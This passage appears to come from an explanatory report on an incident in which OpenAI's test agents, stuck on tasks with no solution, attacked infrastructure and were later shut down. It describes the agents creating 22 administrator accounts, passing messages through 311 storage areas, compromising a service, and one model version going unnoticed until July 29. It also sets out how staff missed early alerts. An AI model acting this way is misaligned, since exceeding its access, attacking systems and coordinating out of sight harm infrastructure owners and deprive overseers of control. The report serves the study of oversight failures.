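Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were generally more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

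When honest attempts kept failing, these agents turned to actions that were much more likely to get them shut down. An agent that persists too long at an impossible task may therefore raise its own r, rather than only waste time as the usual account assumes.

OpenAI had turned off some normal safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In early experiments after the incident, its standard instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Agents probably behave much less extremely in ordinary use.

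#### How the run ended

People noticed signs of trouble several times before they stopped the tests. An alert on June 27 led staff to the message board, but they decided the test could continue. They found the compromised service on July 5, repaired it, and let testing resume. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a day after another alert.

The response then became much stronger. Early on July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and closed 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked the test completely and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

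METR mostly investigated July 7 to 13 and didn't check OpenAI's report, so these accounts of the earlier interruption and the final shutdown come only from OpenAI. If they are right, a constant r describes the risk from people poorly. The chance of a shutdown stayed low for weeks while staff saw separate technical problems, then became almost certain once they understood what the agents were doing. Even then, one little-used version from the same model family went unnoticed until July 29.
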